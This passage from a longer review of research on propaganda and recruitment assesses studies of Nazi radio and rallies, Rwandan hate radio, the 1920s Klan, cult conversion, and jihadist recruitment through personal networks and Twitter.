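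A massacre nearly six centuries earlier may seem a strange measure of opinion in the 1930s, so Adena and colleagues also used the 1924 vote for a far-right party that stood in for the Nazis while they were banned. Radio again had a larger effect in places with more prior support, about double the average in places one standard deviation above the mean. In the quarter of places with the least support, radio typically had no effect. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that propaganda works better on people who already lean towards it. The evidence that it can backfire is weaker, because it comes mainly from the cities with no medieval pogrom.

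Backfire would also be hard to reconcile with Coppock's claim that everyone moves in the same direction after hearing the same information. But that claim is about opinions, and the deportation counts reflect what whole towns did. A few people who became determined to protect their neighbours could lower a town's count even if most listeners had become slightly more antisemitic.

Weimar radio reduced the Nazi vote but had no detectable effect on how many people joined the Nazi Party in 1932. Those recruits were presumably already too committed for government broadcasts to dissuade them.

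### Hate radio in Rwanda

A notorious case of radio propaganda comes from the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which members of the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which Hutu extremists had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. An international court later convicted its founders of inciting genocide.

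Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the killing RTLM caused. He could do this because a single hilltop between a Rwandan village and the transmitter can block reception. He compared villages within the same small administrative area and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter, so that the remaining differences in reception came mostly from chance variation in the terrain. He measured participation by the number of people in each village whom local courts prosecuted for violence during the genocide. About 77,000 people faced charges for organised violence, mostly committed with militias, and 432,000 for violence outside any such group.

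Rwandan villages with better reception of RTLM, a radio station that called for genocide, had more perpetrators. A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage raised participation by 12 to 13%. Another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect, so access to radio as such was not the cause. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the national total, to RTLM.

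More people in a village joined militias when more people in neighbouring villages could hear RTLM, whether or not the village itself could receive the station. This spillover added an estimated 16,000 militia members, compared with 6,000 from direct reception. The combined 22,000 make up 29% of everyone prosecuted for organised violence. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes another 29,000 perpetrators to the radio, but they are only about 7% of those who acted outside the militias, and he found no spillover among them. Radio had a proportionally larger effect where an existing group could pass the message on and recruit.

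The political scientist Scott Straus had argued in 2007 that radio mattered much less than most writers on Rwanda assumed. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of that work, he points out that killing took place all over the country, though RTLM probably did not reach all of it. Straus sees the hills, which Yanagizawa-Drott uses as a natural experiment, as a reason to doubt that FM radio could have had mass effects. He also objects that the timing does not fit. Violence did not begin earliest where reception was probably best, and most of the killing was over by early May, while the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards.

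Straus's last objection rests on his 2002 survey of 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. Of those who answered the question, 85% said radio had not led them to take part. None named it as the most important reason. Most said somebody had recruited them in person, typically a local official or a group of violent men who went from house to house or came to a bar or market.

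Some of this evidence is weak. The court's archive contains transcripts of 34 broadcasts. Only four definitely date from the worst month of killing and eleven are undated, so the apparent lull in incitement may be a gap in the record. The data on the station's range also conflict. Straus relies on a technician's testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the west, was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott, using specifications from the government's broadcasting agency, lists the Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts. If he is right, RTLM reached much more of the countryside than Straus supposed.

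The survey is harder to set aside, but it fits the spillovers better than it first seems. Suppose a broadcast persuades one militia leader, who then recruits twenty men in the next village. All twenty would truthfully say that a visitor recruited them, not the radio. Yanagizawa-Drott interprets his results in much this way and cites Straus's interviews in support. The 15% who did blame the radio were also more likely to have led attacks and committed more violence, though Straus points out that such men may have tuned in because they were already extreme.

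Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott differ less about the size of the effect than their reputations suggest. Straus calls it "marginal but real", which could describe Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of one perpetrator in ten, although that amounts to some 51,000 people. How much the radio's effect depended on other conditions is still disputed. Straus attributes the genocide mainly to the civil war, a state that could mobilise people in every village and a long history of sorting people by ethnicity. When an earlier version of Yanagizawa-Drott's study appeared, Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* observed that an average effect of radio reception can't refute a claim of that kind. Every village in the comparison was in the same war under the same government, so the 10% is the effect of adding RTLM to those conditions. It doesn't show what RTLM could have done in a peaceful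 country.

### Audience, content and permission to act

None of these comparisons varied the skill of the speaker. German districts with a good signal all heard Hitler, and Rwandan villages in range all heard the same presenters. The results show that a given propagandist does better with a larger audience, but not how a less skilled one would have done with the same transmitters.

These estimates also don't separate the effect of the audience from that of the content. When the Nazis took over German radio, listeners simultaneously began hearing Hitler and stopped hearing ministers warn against him. The 2.9-point estimate combines the effects of both changes. Adena and colleagues could tell which way the broadcasts leaned but not how strongly, so they could not separate the effect of the Nazis gaining a channel from that of their opponents losing one.

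Content can also attract an audience. RTLM began in competition with the government's Radio Rwanda and soon became more popular, which Dissent's *Echoes of Violence* attributes to "a combination of virulence, humor, and style". On the morning after the president's plane was shot down, Radio Rwanda played classical music while RTLM reported the news. A map of signal strength shows where transmitters and hills allowed people to receive each station, but not whether they chose to listen. RTLM's staff were evidently skilled at attracting listeners, though that is a different skill from arguing well.

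It is also unclear how much the broadcasts changed what people wanted and how much they told people what they could get away with. RTLM told listeners that the authorities would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that Hutus who refused to join in might be treated as enemies. People who already wanted their neighbours' property did not need persuading once they knew this. The same uncertainty applies to Adena and colleagues' estimate that radio accounted for 58% of the people who joined the Nazi Party in the first months after it took over the broadcasts. Some may have come to believe in Nazism, while others may have learned from the radio that membership was now safe and useful.

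Votes are less open to this doubt, since a voter with a secret ballot needs nobody's permission. The cities where Nazi radio backfired and denunciations fell are also evidence of persuasion. Adena and colleagues argue that if broadcasts had only signalled that persecution would go unpunished, they might have had no effect on people who disliked the message, but they would not have reduced denunciations. At least some listeners must therefore have changed their minds about the regime. This doesn't show how much of the increase in denunciations elsewhere was due to persuasion.

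There is no equivalent test for Rwanda, where the distinction affects how much the presenters' talent could have mattered. Listeners who wanted to know whether the government would punish them needed a source they believed spoke for the government. A mayor with a loudspeaker could have told them as well as RTLM did, but even a far more eloquent station could not have done so without the government behind it.

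## Speeches, marches and local organisation

Hitler had no access to radio until January 1933, so he campaigned mainly by speaking to crowds. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) estimates how many votes those speeches won. It studies Hitler because speeches should have worked for him if they worked for anybody. He was famous as a speaker, he campaigned far more than his rivals, and he used loudspeakers and later an aeroplane to reach more people. Bavaria and many other German states had thought him dangerous enough to ban from speaking in public. Between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban, and March 1933, he made 455 public appearances.

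Total attendance at Hitler's speeches was at least 4.5 million, counting anyone who went to three speeches three times. This figure covers only the 362 speeches for which a report of the crowd survives. Nazi newspapers exaggerated the crowds, so Selb and Munzert treated police counts as accurate and scaled down the newspapers' figures where there was no police count. About 44 million Germans could vote in 1932, so even if nobody went twice, only about one voter in ten heard Hitler speak in person.

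### Matching the places Hitler visited

The Nazis did not choose Hitler's stops at random, so a simple comparison of visited and unvisited places would be misleading. Selb and Munzert divided Germany into about 1,000 counties and cities and estimated how likely Hitler was to visit each one before each election. They based the estimates on the size of the electorate, the previous Nazi vote, how close the party was to gaining or losing a seat, local party membership, the distance to an airfield, whether Joseph Goebbels spoke there and whether Hitler had visited before. They then paired visited counties with unvisited ones that had been about equally likely to get a visit, and dropped visited counties without a close match.

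A county counted as visited if its main town was within 10 km of a speech. People from neighbouring counties might also have travelled to hear Hitler, and using those counties for comparison would hide part of his effect. Selb and Munzert therefore excluded any unvisited county whose main town was within a further 10 km.

Finally, they compared changes in the vote within each pair. In the presidential runoff of April 1932, for example, Hitler's vote rose by 4.0 percentage points in the unvisited counties and by 5.2 points in the visited ones, so the estimated effect of a visit is 1.2 points. Comparing changes removes the effect of any lasting difference between the counties, such as a larger Catholic population in one. The comparison still assumes that the vote in both counties would have changed by the same amount if Hitler had stayed away.

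| Election | Change in the Nazi vote in matched unvisited counties | Extra change in visited counties |
|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | +12.7 points | +0.4 points |
| April 1932 (presidential runoff) | +4.0 points | +1.2 points |
| July 1932 | +19.3 points | −2.3 points |
| November 1932 | −4.9 points | +0.2 points |
| March 1933 | +11.1 points | +0.5 points |

These are shares of all eligible voters, and only the estimates for the runoff and for July 1932 are statistically significant. The party's rise had little to do with where Hitler spoke. Between 1928 and 1930, for instance, it gained almost as much in the matched counties he did not visit as in those he did.

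President Hindenburg, who had won 49.5% in the first round against Hitler's 30.1%, limited the runoff campaign to six days by decree and did not campaign himself. Hitler hired a plane and made 21 appearances across the country. The effect of these appearances was far too small to win him the presidency, but Selb and Munzert suggest that it was visible because the campaign was so short and one-sided that other messages had little time to cancel it out.

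This one positive result is also fragile, since it comes from only 26 pairs of counties. If it proves that the speeches won votes, then by the same standard they lost the party some votes in July 1932, when it made its greatest gains. It seems more likely that the matching left some differences between the counties.

A visit could also change an election without persuading anybody. In 1930 turnout rose by 2.4 percentage points less in the visited counties than elsewhere, and the Communists seem to have done worse as a result. Selb and Munzert think this fits historians' accounts of Nazi violence around campaign events, which may have scared opponents into staying home.

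### What the comparison of counties leaves open

Hitler may have been very persuasive in person and still have had almost no effect on a county's vote, because most people never heard him and many of those who did were already supporters. Suppose that 12,000 people in a county of 100,000 voters heard him, and that he won the votes of 5% of them, which would be impressive for a single evening. The Nazi vote in the county would rise by 600, or 0.6 percentage points. None of Selb and Munzert's estimates is precise enough to distinguish a gain of that size from zero.

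Selb and Munzert looked for such an effect but found no systematic difference between one visit and several, or between small crowds and large ones. With more detailed data for 1930, they could vary the distance from the speech. In communities within 5 km of a speech, the Nazi vote rose by an extra 2.4 points, but this was only weakly significant. The estimated gain fell to 1.0 point within 10 km and became negative within 25 km. This pattern would be expected if speeches persuaded some people nearby, but it is too weak to prove that they did.

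The Nazis also campaigned heavily in the counties Hitler skipped, so the comparison shows how much he added to the work of less famous speakers. This is more direct evidence on the value of exceptional talent than a comparison with counties that had no campaigning would be. Selb and Munzert cite Dieter Ohr's study of 224 communities in the state of Hesse, which found that the Nazi vote grew more where the party held more local events. Hitler appeared in none of those communities during the period. Ohr's result is a correlation, and organisers may have held more events where support was already growing.

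The greatest gap in the comparison is that it misses effects on the whole country. If newspaper reports of a speech won the party one vote in a hundred everywhere, visited and unvisited counties would gain equally and the estimated effect would be zero. Selb and Munzert doubt that this happened on a large scale, because most public media were hostile to Hitler, the Nazis' national newspaper had a small circulation and the rest of the press was mostly local. But that argument doesn't cover what Hitler did as party leader. After his failed coup in 1923 he decided that the Nazis should seek power through elections, and every Nazi candidate in Germany benefited or suffered from his reputation. Selb and Munzert also accept that his speeches may have raised money and attracted members. They measured the effect of one more speech by Hitler, which could be close to zero even if the party would have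 collapsed without him.

### Two marches through Hamburg

Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025), in *Going Viral*, reached a different conclusion about Nazi propaganda by studying two marches through Hamburg. About 13,000 people took part in the marches, on 17 and 20 April 1932, and the organisers had given the police detailed plans of the routes. Caprettini and colleagues combined the routes with a 1932 address book listing some 400,000 households and with the results from 622 voting precincts of about 1,300 voters each, to calculate what share of each precinct's households lived within 200 metres of a march.

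Two rounds of the presidential election took place in the weeks before the marches, and three parliamentary elections followed over the next eleven months. Across the city, the Nazi vote share rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points. It rose by 1.0 point more in precincts where every household lived near a route than in precincts where none did, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 1.6 points. The paper's introduction gives a gain of almost 2 points, but 1.0 is the main estimate in its results. The difference was still there in March 1933.

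The earlier votes were for Hitler as a presidential candidate and the later ones for his party, which could distort the comparison if voters in some neighbourhoods liked one more than the other. But between the 1930 parliamentary election and the presidential runoff, when the switch was from the party to Hitler, Nazi support had not grown more in precincts near the routes than in the rest. Caprettini and colleagues also simulated 500 pairs of marches along similarly wide and central streets. The effect remained after they adjusted for how likely each precinct was to be near such a march.

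The average combines gains in some neighbourhoods with apparent losses in others. Among precincts where Hitler had won 35% to 40% in April, 77% of those near the marches passed 40% in July, compared with 66% of those further away. Among precincts where he had won only 15% to 20%, the marches seem to have had the opposite effect, with 38% of the exposed precincts passing 20%, compared with 44% of the others. These are raw comparisons, but the full analysis also shows gains at levels of support above 29% and losses below. The hostile precincts had about twice the share of manual workers. Radio propaganda similarly helped the Nazis in some towns and hurt them in others, depending on the towns' predispositions towards them.

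Caprettini and colleagues also tested whether the marches influenced people who had not seen them. To estimate who met whom in Hamburg, they used deaths from the influenza epidemic of 1918. The virus spread through personal contact, so if deaths in two neighbourhoods rose and fell together, their residents probably mixed. The Nazis later gained more votes in precincts with such links to the marching routes, even precincts far from the routes. This indirect influence accounted for about a third of the marches' total effect in July 1932 and about half by November.

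That result is less secure than the direct effect. Neighbourhoods with similar residents tended to catch influenza at similar times, and similar residents may also have turned to the Nazis together for reasons unrelated to the marches. The main version of the measure also gives more weight to links with neighbourhoods where the Nazis gained most, so it partly depends on the outcome it is used to explain, although Caprettini and colleagues report similar results without this weighting.

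The marches contained hardly any argument. Most of the marchers were storm troopers of low social status, some from outside the city, and few onlookers would have recognised them. The marches did not raise turnout. Caprettini and colleagues tentatively conclude that they persuaded middle-class voters, who were tired of disorder, that the Nazis could organise something large and complicated. A further Nazi march in February 1933 had no significant effect, perhaps because the party was already in government and no longer needed to prove itself.

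Caprettini and colleagues offer two reasons why Selb and Munzert found so little effect. Influence can spread through friends and colleagues to the places used for comparison, and losses in hostile areas can cancel gains in friendly ones. The first reason would apply to speeches too if people talked about them in other counties. The second probably applies less, because a march reaches everyone along its route, while people choose whether to attend a speech, and opponents mostly stay away. Caprettini and colleagues found no polarising effect of Hitler's speeches in and around Hamburg.

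The two studies disagree more about interpretation than about the size of the effect. A gain of one point in the streets beside a march is within the margin of error for several of Selb and Munzert's estimates, and would be smaller when averaged over a whole county. But the party could hold many events that each had a small effect. According to Caprettini and colleagues, the Nazis held 34,000 rallies, meetings and marches before the presidential election of 1932. Hitler could appear at only a tiny fraction of them, so the rest depended on people who could book a hall, fill it and find a speaker.

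### Clubs and the first members in town

Before the Nazis won many votes, they built a large membership that paid dues, campaigned and talked to friends and relatives. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) studied why the party recruited faster in some places than in others. They counted the clubs in 229 German towns and cities in the 1920s, including choirs, gymnastics clubs, veterans' associations and pigeon breeders, and compared the number per resident with a sample of the party's membership records.

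Between 1925 and January 1933, about 35 people per 1,000 residents joined the Nazi Party in towns with more clubs than the median, compared with about 28 in towns with fewer, a difference of 27%. After adjusting for factors such as religion, the share of industrial workers and town size, Satyanath and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in club density was associated with at least 15% faster recruitment. Whether the clubs were military or civilian, or mixed social classes, made little difference. Towns with more party members in turn gave the Nazis more votes.

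These findings contradict an old theory, associated with Hannah Arendt among others, that totalitarian movements recruit isolated people who have lost their social ties. Satyanath and colleagues argue that clubs helped the party because club members heard its message through people they knew, and came to trust its officials. Two patterns support this. In towns with many clubs, each party member brought in more new ones, and clubs mattered most while the party was still small and had few other ways to reach people.

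Towns with many clubs may have differed in other ways that made residents more receptive to Nazism. To address this, Satyanath and colleagues look at clubs that existed long before the Nazi Party. German states restricted clubs until the revolution of 1848, and the restrictions then ended at different times in different places, depending partly on local officials. The clubs that formed often lasted for generations. Many of the early ones were democratic and had little in common with the Nazis, yet towns with more clubs in the 1860s also had more people joining the Nazi Party some sixty years later. Hidden sympathy for Nazism is therefore an unlikely explanation, though early clubs could still have affected a town in ways that did not involve later clubs.

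Satyanath and colleagues found no relationship between the density of clubs and Nazi recruitment in German states with more stable governments. Other parties did not gain from clubs as the Nazis did. A network of clubs can spread a message quickly, but people also need a reason to want it, which in this case may have been that their government was failing.

The Nazi party also needed people to found its local branches. In *Movement Development and Organizational Networks* (2003), the sociologist Helmut Anheier studied the "single members" who joined between 1925 and 1930 in places without a branch, some of whom went on to found one. He found that they were seldom loners. They tended to have roots in the local middle class and in nationalist associations, so they already knew people they could recruit. Founding a branch surely took some skill, but it was skill in organising and using local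 contacts rather than in oratory.

### Teaching speakers by post

The Nazi party trained many speakers for its new branches. *Mail-order Demagogues* (Ó'Broin, 2016) describes a correspondence school run by Fritz Reinhardt, a party official, which taught about 6,000 propaganda speakers between 1928 and 1933. Reinhardt made it cheaper for the party to train a speaker than to print a poster, and he also supplied material. Before the September 1930 election, the party issued a 48-page pamphlet for speakers throughout Germany. Calvin University has published the pamphlet in its archive of Nazi propaganda.

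Ó'Broin claims that more voters heard Reinhardt's promises than heard those of any other Nazi, including Hitler. This is plausible, because if each of the 6,000 graduates spoke only ten times, to a hundred people each time, their audiences would add up to six million, more than the estimated total for Hitler's speeches. Reinhardt did not have to be present, or even be a good speaker, for his arguments to reach these audiences.

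Historians have disagreed about how much skill the course taught. Joachim Fest and Dietrich Orlow dismissed it as primitive rote learning of stock phrases, but Ó'Broin disputes this. Some Nazis also had doubts. One party text translated by Calvin University warns that a speaker school cannot make up for what a student lacks, and complains that many meetings felt like university lectures.

On either view, intelligence could still matter at the centre of an organisation. One person who can work out which promises appeal to farmers or shopkeepers can pass them on to thousands of others who could not have worked this out themselves. An organisation might therefore need only a few clever people, and their cleverness could have far more effect than a lone speaker's. But the evidence on Reinhardt's school covers only the number and cost of its speakers, not how many votes they won or whether a less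 clever course would have won fewer.

### The Ku Klux Klan's sales force

In the United States, the Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s recruited on an even larger scale but achieved much less. Former Confederates had founded the first Klan after the Civil War, and it terrorised freed slaves until the federal government suppressed it in the 1870s. William Simmons, a doctor in Georgia and a keen member of other fraternal lodges, revived it in 1915 after seeing *The Birth of a Nation*, a hugely popular film that glorified the original. Despite the publicity from the film, the new Klan remained fairly small for almost five years.

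*Hatred and Profits* (Fryer and Levitt, 2012) traces the Klan's later growth to a business deal. In June 1920 Simmons handed recruitment to two professional publicists, Edward Clarke and Elizabeth Tyler, in return for $8 of every $10 initiation fee. They sent more than 1,000 recruiters across the South and Southwest and told them to exploit whichever prejudice was strongest locally, whether against Catholics, Jews or Black people. By 1924 the Klan had between 1.5 million and 4 million members, though the higher figures come from its own leaders, who had reason to exaggerate. An internal census in Indiana in 1925 counted 162,267 members, about 18% of those eligible to join.

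The Klan's ideas and leader were much the same just before and just after the deal, which suggests that the sales force made the difference. The timing alone can't prove this, because hostility to immigrants and a general enthusiasm for fraternal lodges also helped recruitment in those years. The recruiters changed the message as well as the organisation, adapting their pitch to each area. That took some knowledge of the customers, but a travelling salesman could learn it by noticing which pitch brought in fees.

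The system made a few people rich. Fryer and Levitt estimate that at the peak, Indiana alone brought the national leader nearly $4.4 million a year and the head of the Indiana Klan $2.6 million, in 2011 dollars. Average income per person in the United States was then about $8,700, also in 2011 dollars.

To find out what all these members achieved, Fryer and Levitt compared counties in Indiana and Pennsylvania that had many Klansmen with counties that had few. They also used the collapse of the Indiana Klan, which fell apart within two years after a court convicted its leader of murder. Local prejudice presumably did not fade so fast, so any change that followed would more likely be due to the loss of the organisation.

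Fryer and Levitt found little evidence that the Klan affected lynchings or caused Black or foreign-born residents to move away. Its effect on vote totals also appeared small. Historians have credited the Klan with electing many politicians, and in 1925 Indiana had a governor it had endorsed and a legislature it controlled. Even there, they found little sign that new laws advanced the Klan's aims.

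As in the study of Hitler's speeches, comparing counties would miss an effect that was similar everywhere. If the Klan made politicians throughout Indiana more hostile to Catholics, counties with many members and counties with few would have changed together. Data on lynchings and migration also don't capture everything that a cross burning or a boycott did to the people it targeted. Even so, the measured effects are strikingly small for an organisation that had enrolled nearly a fifth of the eligible people in a state.

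One explanation is that the Klan mostly signed up people who already agreed with it, and that they paid for robes, rituals and the company of like-minded neighbours, then voted much as they would have anyway. Recruiters were paid for each person who joined, so they had little reason to care whether members stayed or did anything afterwards. Nazi branches also collected dues, but they put their members to work on the next election. Fryer and Levitt think the way the Klan paid its recruiters would have made it unstable even without the murder. By 1930 its membership had fallen to perhaps 1% of the peak, while lodges such as the Elks, which had grown alongside it, carried on.

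## How cults and extremist groups recruit

Party records show that the Nazis recruited faster in towns with many clubs, but they do not show how individual members recruited their friends. Sociologists have observed this kind of recruitment in small religious movements. They found that people usually join through someone they know, and that many make friends in the group before they believe its doctrine.

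Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, studied a group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the world to the state of Eden by 1967. They disguised its name, but it was the first American branch of the Unification Church, which the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon founded in 1954 and whose members later became known as Moonies. They did most of their observation between early 1962 and mid-1963, by which time the group had 21 converts.

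Moon's missionary arrived in 1959. Her first convert was a housewife, whose two friends in the neighbourhood also joined. One friend's husband followed her, and then his co-worker joined. Later converts either knew a member already or made friends with one before they converted. Several people became attached to the group while they still doubted its teachings, including the missionary herself when she first met Moon in Korea. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

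The missionary had not planned to recruit this way. *The Market for Martyrs* (Iannaccone, 2006) reports that she tried lectures and press releases, and that the group later tried radio spots and public meetings in rented halls, all without winning a single convert. The same people offered the same doctrine both ways, so their intelligence can't explain the difference in results. But these failures don't show that broadcasting had no effect. If one listener in 100,000 were willing to join, radio spots that reached 20,000 people would probably win no converts.

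Friendship with a member was one of seven conditions that Lofland and Stark thought a convert had to meet. A person also had to be under long-standing strain, see problems in religious terms, be looking for a new faith and have reached a turning point, such as failing at college. Friends outside the group had to be absent or unable to hold the person back. To devote their lives to the cause rather than only profess belief, converts also needed intensive contact with other members. The 15 converts with complete data met all seven conditions, but this is a weak test because Lofland and Stark based the conditions on the same people. Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies in *What Have We Learned from Process Models* and found the most support for friendship with members and intensive contact.

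*Social Networks and Social Movements* (Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson, 1980) compares how several movements found their members, to explain why some people join when others with the same grievances do not. About four-fifths of American recruits to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement from Japan, came through friends, relatives or other acquaintances. The Hare Krishna movement was the exception, recruiting very few members that way and many in public places. Snow and colleagues explain that its members lived communally and had largely cut themselves off from outsiders, so they had few outside friends to recruit.

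In *Networks of Faith* (1980), Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge used the records of a Mormon mission in Washington state. When missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, about one call in 1,000 eventually led to a conversion. When they first met someone in the home of that person's Mormon friend or relative, about half of these people converted. *Networks and Religion Ties That Bind* (2014) explains that this makes ordinary members, not the missionaries, the church's main recruiters.

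Friendship does not explain all of this 500-fold difference. People who agree to meet missionaries at a friend's house are often interested already, and members presumably invite the friends they think most likely to accept. But even if this selection inflated the second figure tenfold, a meeting in a friend's home would still be fifty times as productive as a call on a stranger.

*Social Networks and Conversion* (Lewis, 2014) presents data from a variety of new religions in which personal networks were not always the main point of first contact and the pattern changed as a movement developed. Iannaccone, by contrast, treats it as a law that people almost never convert unless they become more attached to members than to nonmembers. Both could be right if some people first meet a movement through a book or a stranger and make friends in it later. That would make the law harder to test, because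 anyone who spends months in a group will probably make friends there whether or not friendship converts them.

### How many people the Unification Church kept

By the 1970s many parents believed that the Unification Church brainwashed its recruits with techniques that nobody could resist. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up the faith. Barker (1986) describes in *Religious Movements* how such claims gained sympathy after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of Jim Jones, the leader of a different religious group, died in a mass suicide and murder in Guyana.

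To find out whether the Unification Church's recruitment techniques were irresistible, the sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than 1,000 people who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did had left within two years. *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of her book on the research (Sexton, 1984), reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

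Iannaccone also reports from the book that, of everyone who visited one of the church's centres, fewer than one in 200 were still in the movement two years later. If 40 of 1,000 workshop guests became lasting members, those 1,000 guests must have come from more than 8,000 visitors.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Visited a centre | More than 8,000 | – |
| Attended a workshop | 1,000 | Less than 12.5% |
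| Joined for more than a week | 100 | 10% |
| Full-time members two years later | 40 | 40% |

The estimate of 8,000 assumes nobody became a lasting member without attending a workshop. The losses also continued after two years. *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* quotes a later book in which Barker puts the share who joined for more than a week slightly lower, at 8%, and says that by the mid-1980s at least 999 in every 1,000 visitors had resisted the church's persuasion.

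These figures rule out irresistible persuasion, but 4% is a high rate for a group that expects members to give up their careers and let Moon choose whom they marry. It is high partly because the guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with the church, which most of the public would not have done. The average could also hide a powerful effect on a few unusually susceptible people, although Sexton notes that Barker found no clear sign that members were especially suggestible.

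London's workshops may have been gentler than American ones, but an American study had a similar result. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter tested people at several points during a 21-day series of workshops. Of the 104 people who started, 71% left after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. By the end, those who joined believed the doctrine no more than those who dropped out late, and felt no closer to the group. However, they had weaker personal ties outside it. Only about nine people joined, so the evidence is weak, but it is useful to compare them with people who heard the same lectures and chose not to join.

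Children raised in the church heard far more of its teachings than any weekend guest, but Barker found that a large majority of the first cohort of these children had left the church.

Moon was also well known. *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) cites a survey from the late 1970s of just over 1,000 Americans born between 1940 and 1952. Only 3% had not heard of him, but only 1% admitted to admiring him, and his church probably never had more than a few thousand Western members. But much of what the public had heard about him came from hostile news coverage, so his fame does not show how many people would have joined if his own message had reached them.

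### Friendship and kinship in jihadist groups

Iannaccone argues, mostly by analogy with peaceful religious groups, that the same social processes operate in militant ones. More direct evidence comes from *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004), by Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer. He compiled biographies of 172 members of al-Qaeda and allied groups from sources such as trial records and press reports. Among the members he had enough information about, friendship played a part in joining for about two-thirds, and kinship for about one in seven. Friends often joined together, as some of the organisers of the attacks of 11 September 2001 did in Hamburg. Sageman found little sign of professional recruiters seeking people out. About 70% of the members joined while living outside the country where they grew up, and many were lonely there. Like Galanter's converts, they may therefore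 have had few people nearby to discourage them from joining.

Sageman had no comparison group of people who stayed out although their friends had joined. Suppose 1,000 people in a city have a friend in a militant group and 20 of them join, while five of the other 99,000 join. A study of the 25 recruits would find that 80% had a friend in the group, even though 98% of the people with such a friend did not join. Friends also tend to share opinions and circumstances, so some of the 20 might have joined without their friends' influence.

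The records may exaggerate the role of friends. Police investigating a plot look for accomplices, so a defendant's friendships are more likely to reach a court file than the videos he watched alone. Interviews have other weaknesses. Barker warns that people's accounts of their conversions become more selective with time, and that former members who were deprogrammed condemn their old movement more than those who left by themselves. Discussing Lofland and Stark's theory, McKinnon argues that converts reconstruct their past in the light of their new faith, so the strain and searching they recall may partly result from the conversion.

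The home towns of people who joined Islamic State are evidence about recruitment that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. After the group seized large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014, foreigners travelled there from most of the world, but disproportionately from certain places. *Foreign Fighters* (2015), by the Soufan Group, a security consultancy, highlights Lisleby, a district of about 6,000 people in the Norwegian town of Fredrikstad. At least eight residents, or one in 750, went to Syria. About 80 people had gone from Norway as a whole, or one in 65,000, so Lisleby's rate was more than eighty times the national one.

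Islamic State's videos were available all over Norway, so videos alone would probably have produced a more even spread of recruits. But a cluster does not prove that friends recruited each other, because it can also arise when residents share the same grievances or local preacher. Sean Reynolds and Mohammed Hafez looked for direct links between recruits in their study of 99 people, *Social Network Analysis of German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq* (2019). They found strong support for recruitment through personal ties, modest support for the idea that poor integration drove people to leave, and very little for radicalisation through social media.

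### Islamic State on Twitter

Social media gave Islamic State a large audience. *The ISIS Twitter Census* (2015), by J. M. Berger and Jonathon Morgan, estimated that its supporters used at least 46,000 Twitter accounts between September and December 2014. Most of these accounts supported the group openly, unlike state-run campaigns that conceal their sponsors. The accounts averaged about 1,000 followers, far more than an ordinary user had.

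Berger and Morgan attribute much of ISIS's success on Twitter to between 500 and 2,000 accounts that posted in intense bursts. These made up between 1% and 4% of the accounts that supported ISIS. They mostly repeated and spread other people's material, which took persistence and coordination more than skill in argument. But follower counts overstate reach when supporters follow each other, and Berger and Morgan did not measure how many readers the posts persuaded.

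Twitter had suspended at least 1,000 accounts supporting Islamic State by the end of 2014, and it later removed many more. *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* (2016), by Berger and Heather Perez, found that suspended English-speaking supporters often came back under new names, but those suspended repeatedly lost large numbers of followers. Twitter treated supporters of other jihadist groups more leniently. *Disrupting Daesh* (2017), by Maura Conway and colleagues, found that their accounts could gain thirteen times as many followers as those supporting Islamic State.

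Many supporters moved to Telegram, a messaging service where they could run channels with less interference. A public channel there could keep existing sympathisers informed, but people who weren't looking for it were less likely to come across it. In November 2019 Telegram carried out a mass removal with Europol, the European police agency. Amarnath Amarasingam, Shiraz Maher and Charlie Winter found in *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* (2021) that this sharply reduced the lifespan and reach of the group's channels, and that attempts to settle on other services did not restore what it had lost.

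A smaller audience may also be more extreme. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One was made up of supporters of Donald Trump and the other of "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. They report that both communities attracted fewer newcomers and became less active after the move, but that the language of the Trump supporters who moved became more hostile.

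The studies of account removal are good evidence that reach depends heavily on access to a large platform, but weaker evidence about recruitment. None of them included a count of recruits, and Islamic State was losing its territory during the same years, which made it less attractive to join regardless of what happened to its accounts.

### Anwar al-Awlaki

If any jihadist persuaded people by his own talent, it was probably Anwar al-Awlaki. Born in New Mexico to Yemeni parents, he preached at mosques in the United States and became popular with English-speaking Muslims through recorded lectures, many about the lives of the prophets. He moved to Yemen in 2004, openly called for attacks on Americans and joined al-Qaeda's branch there. An American drone strike killed him in September 2011.

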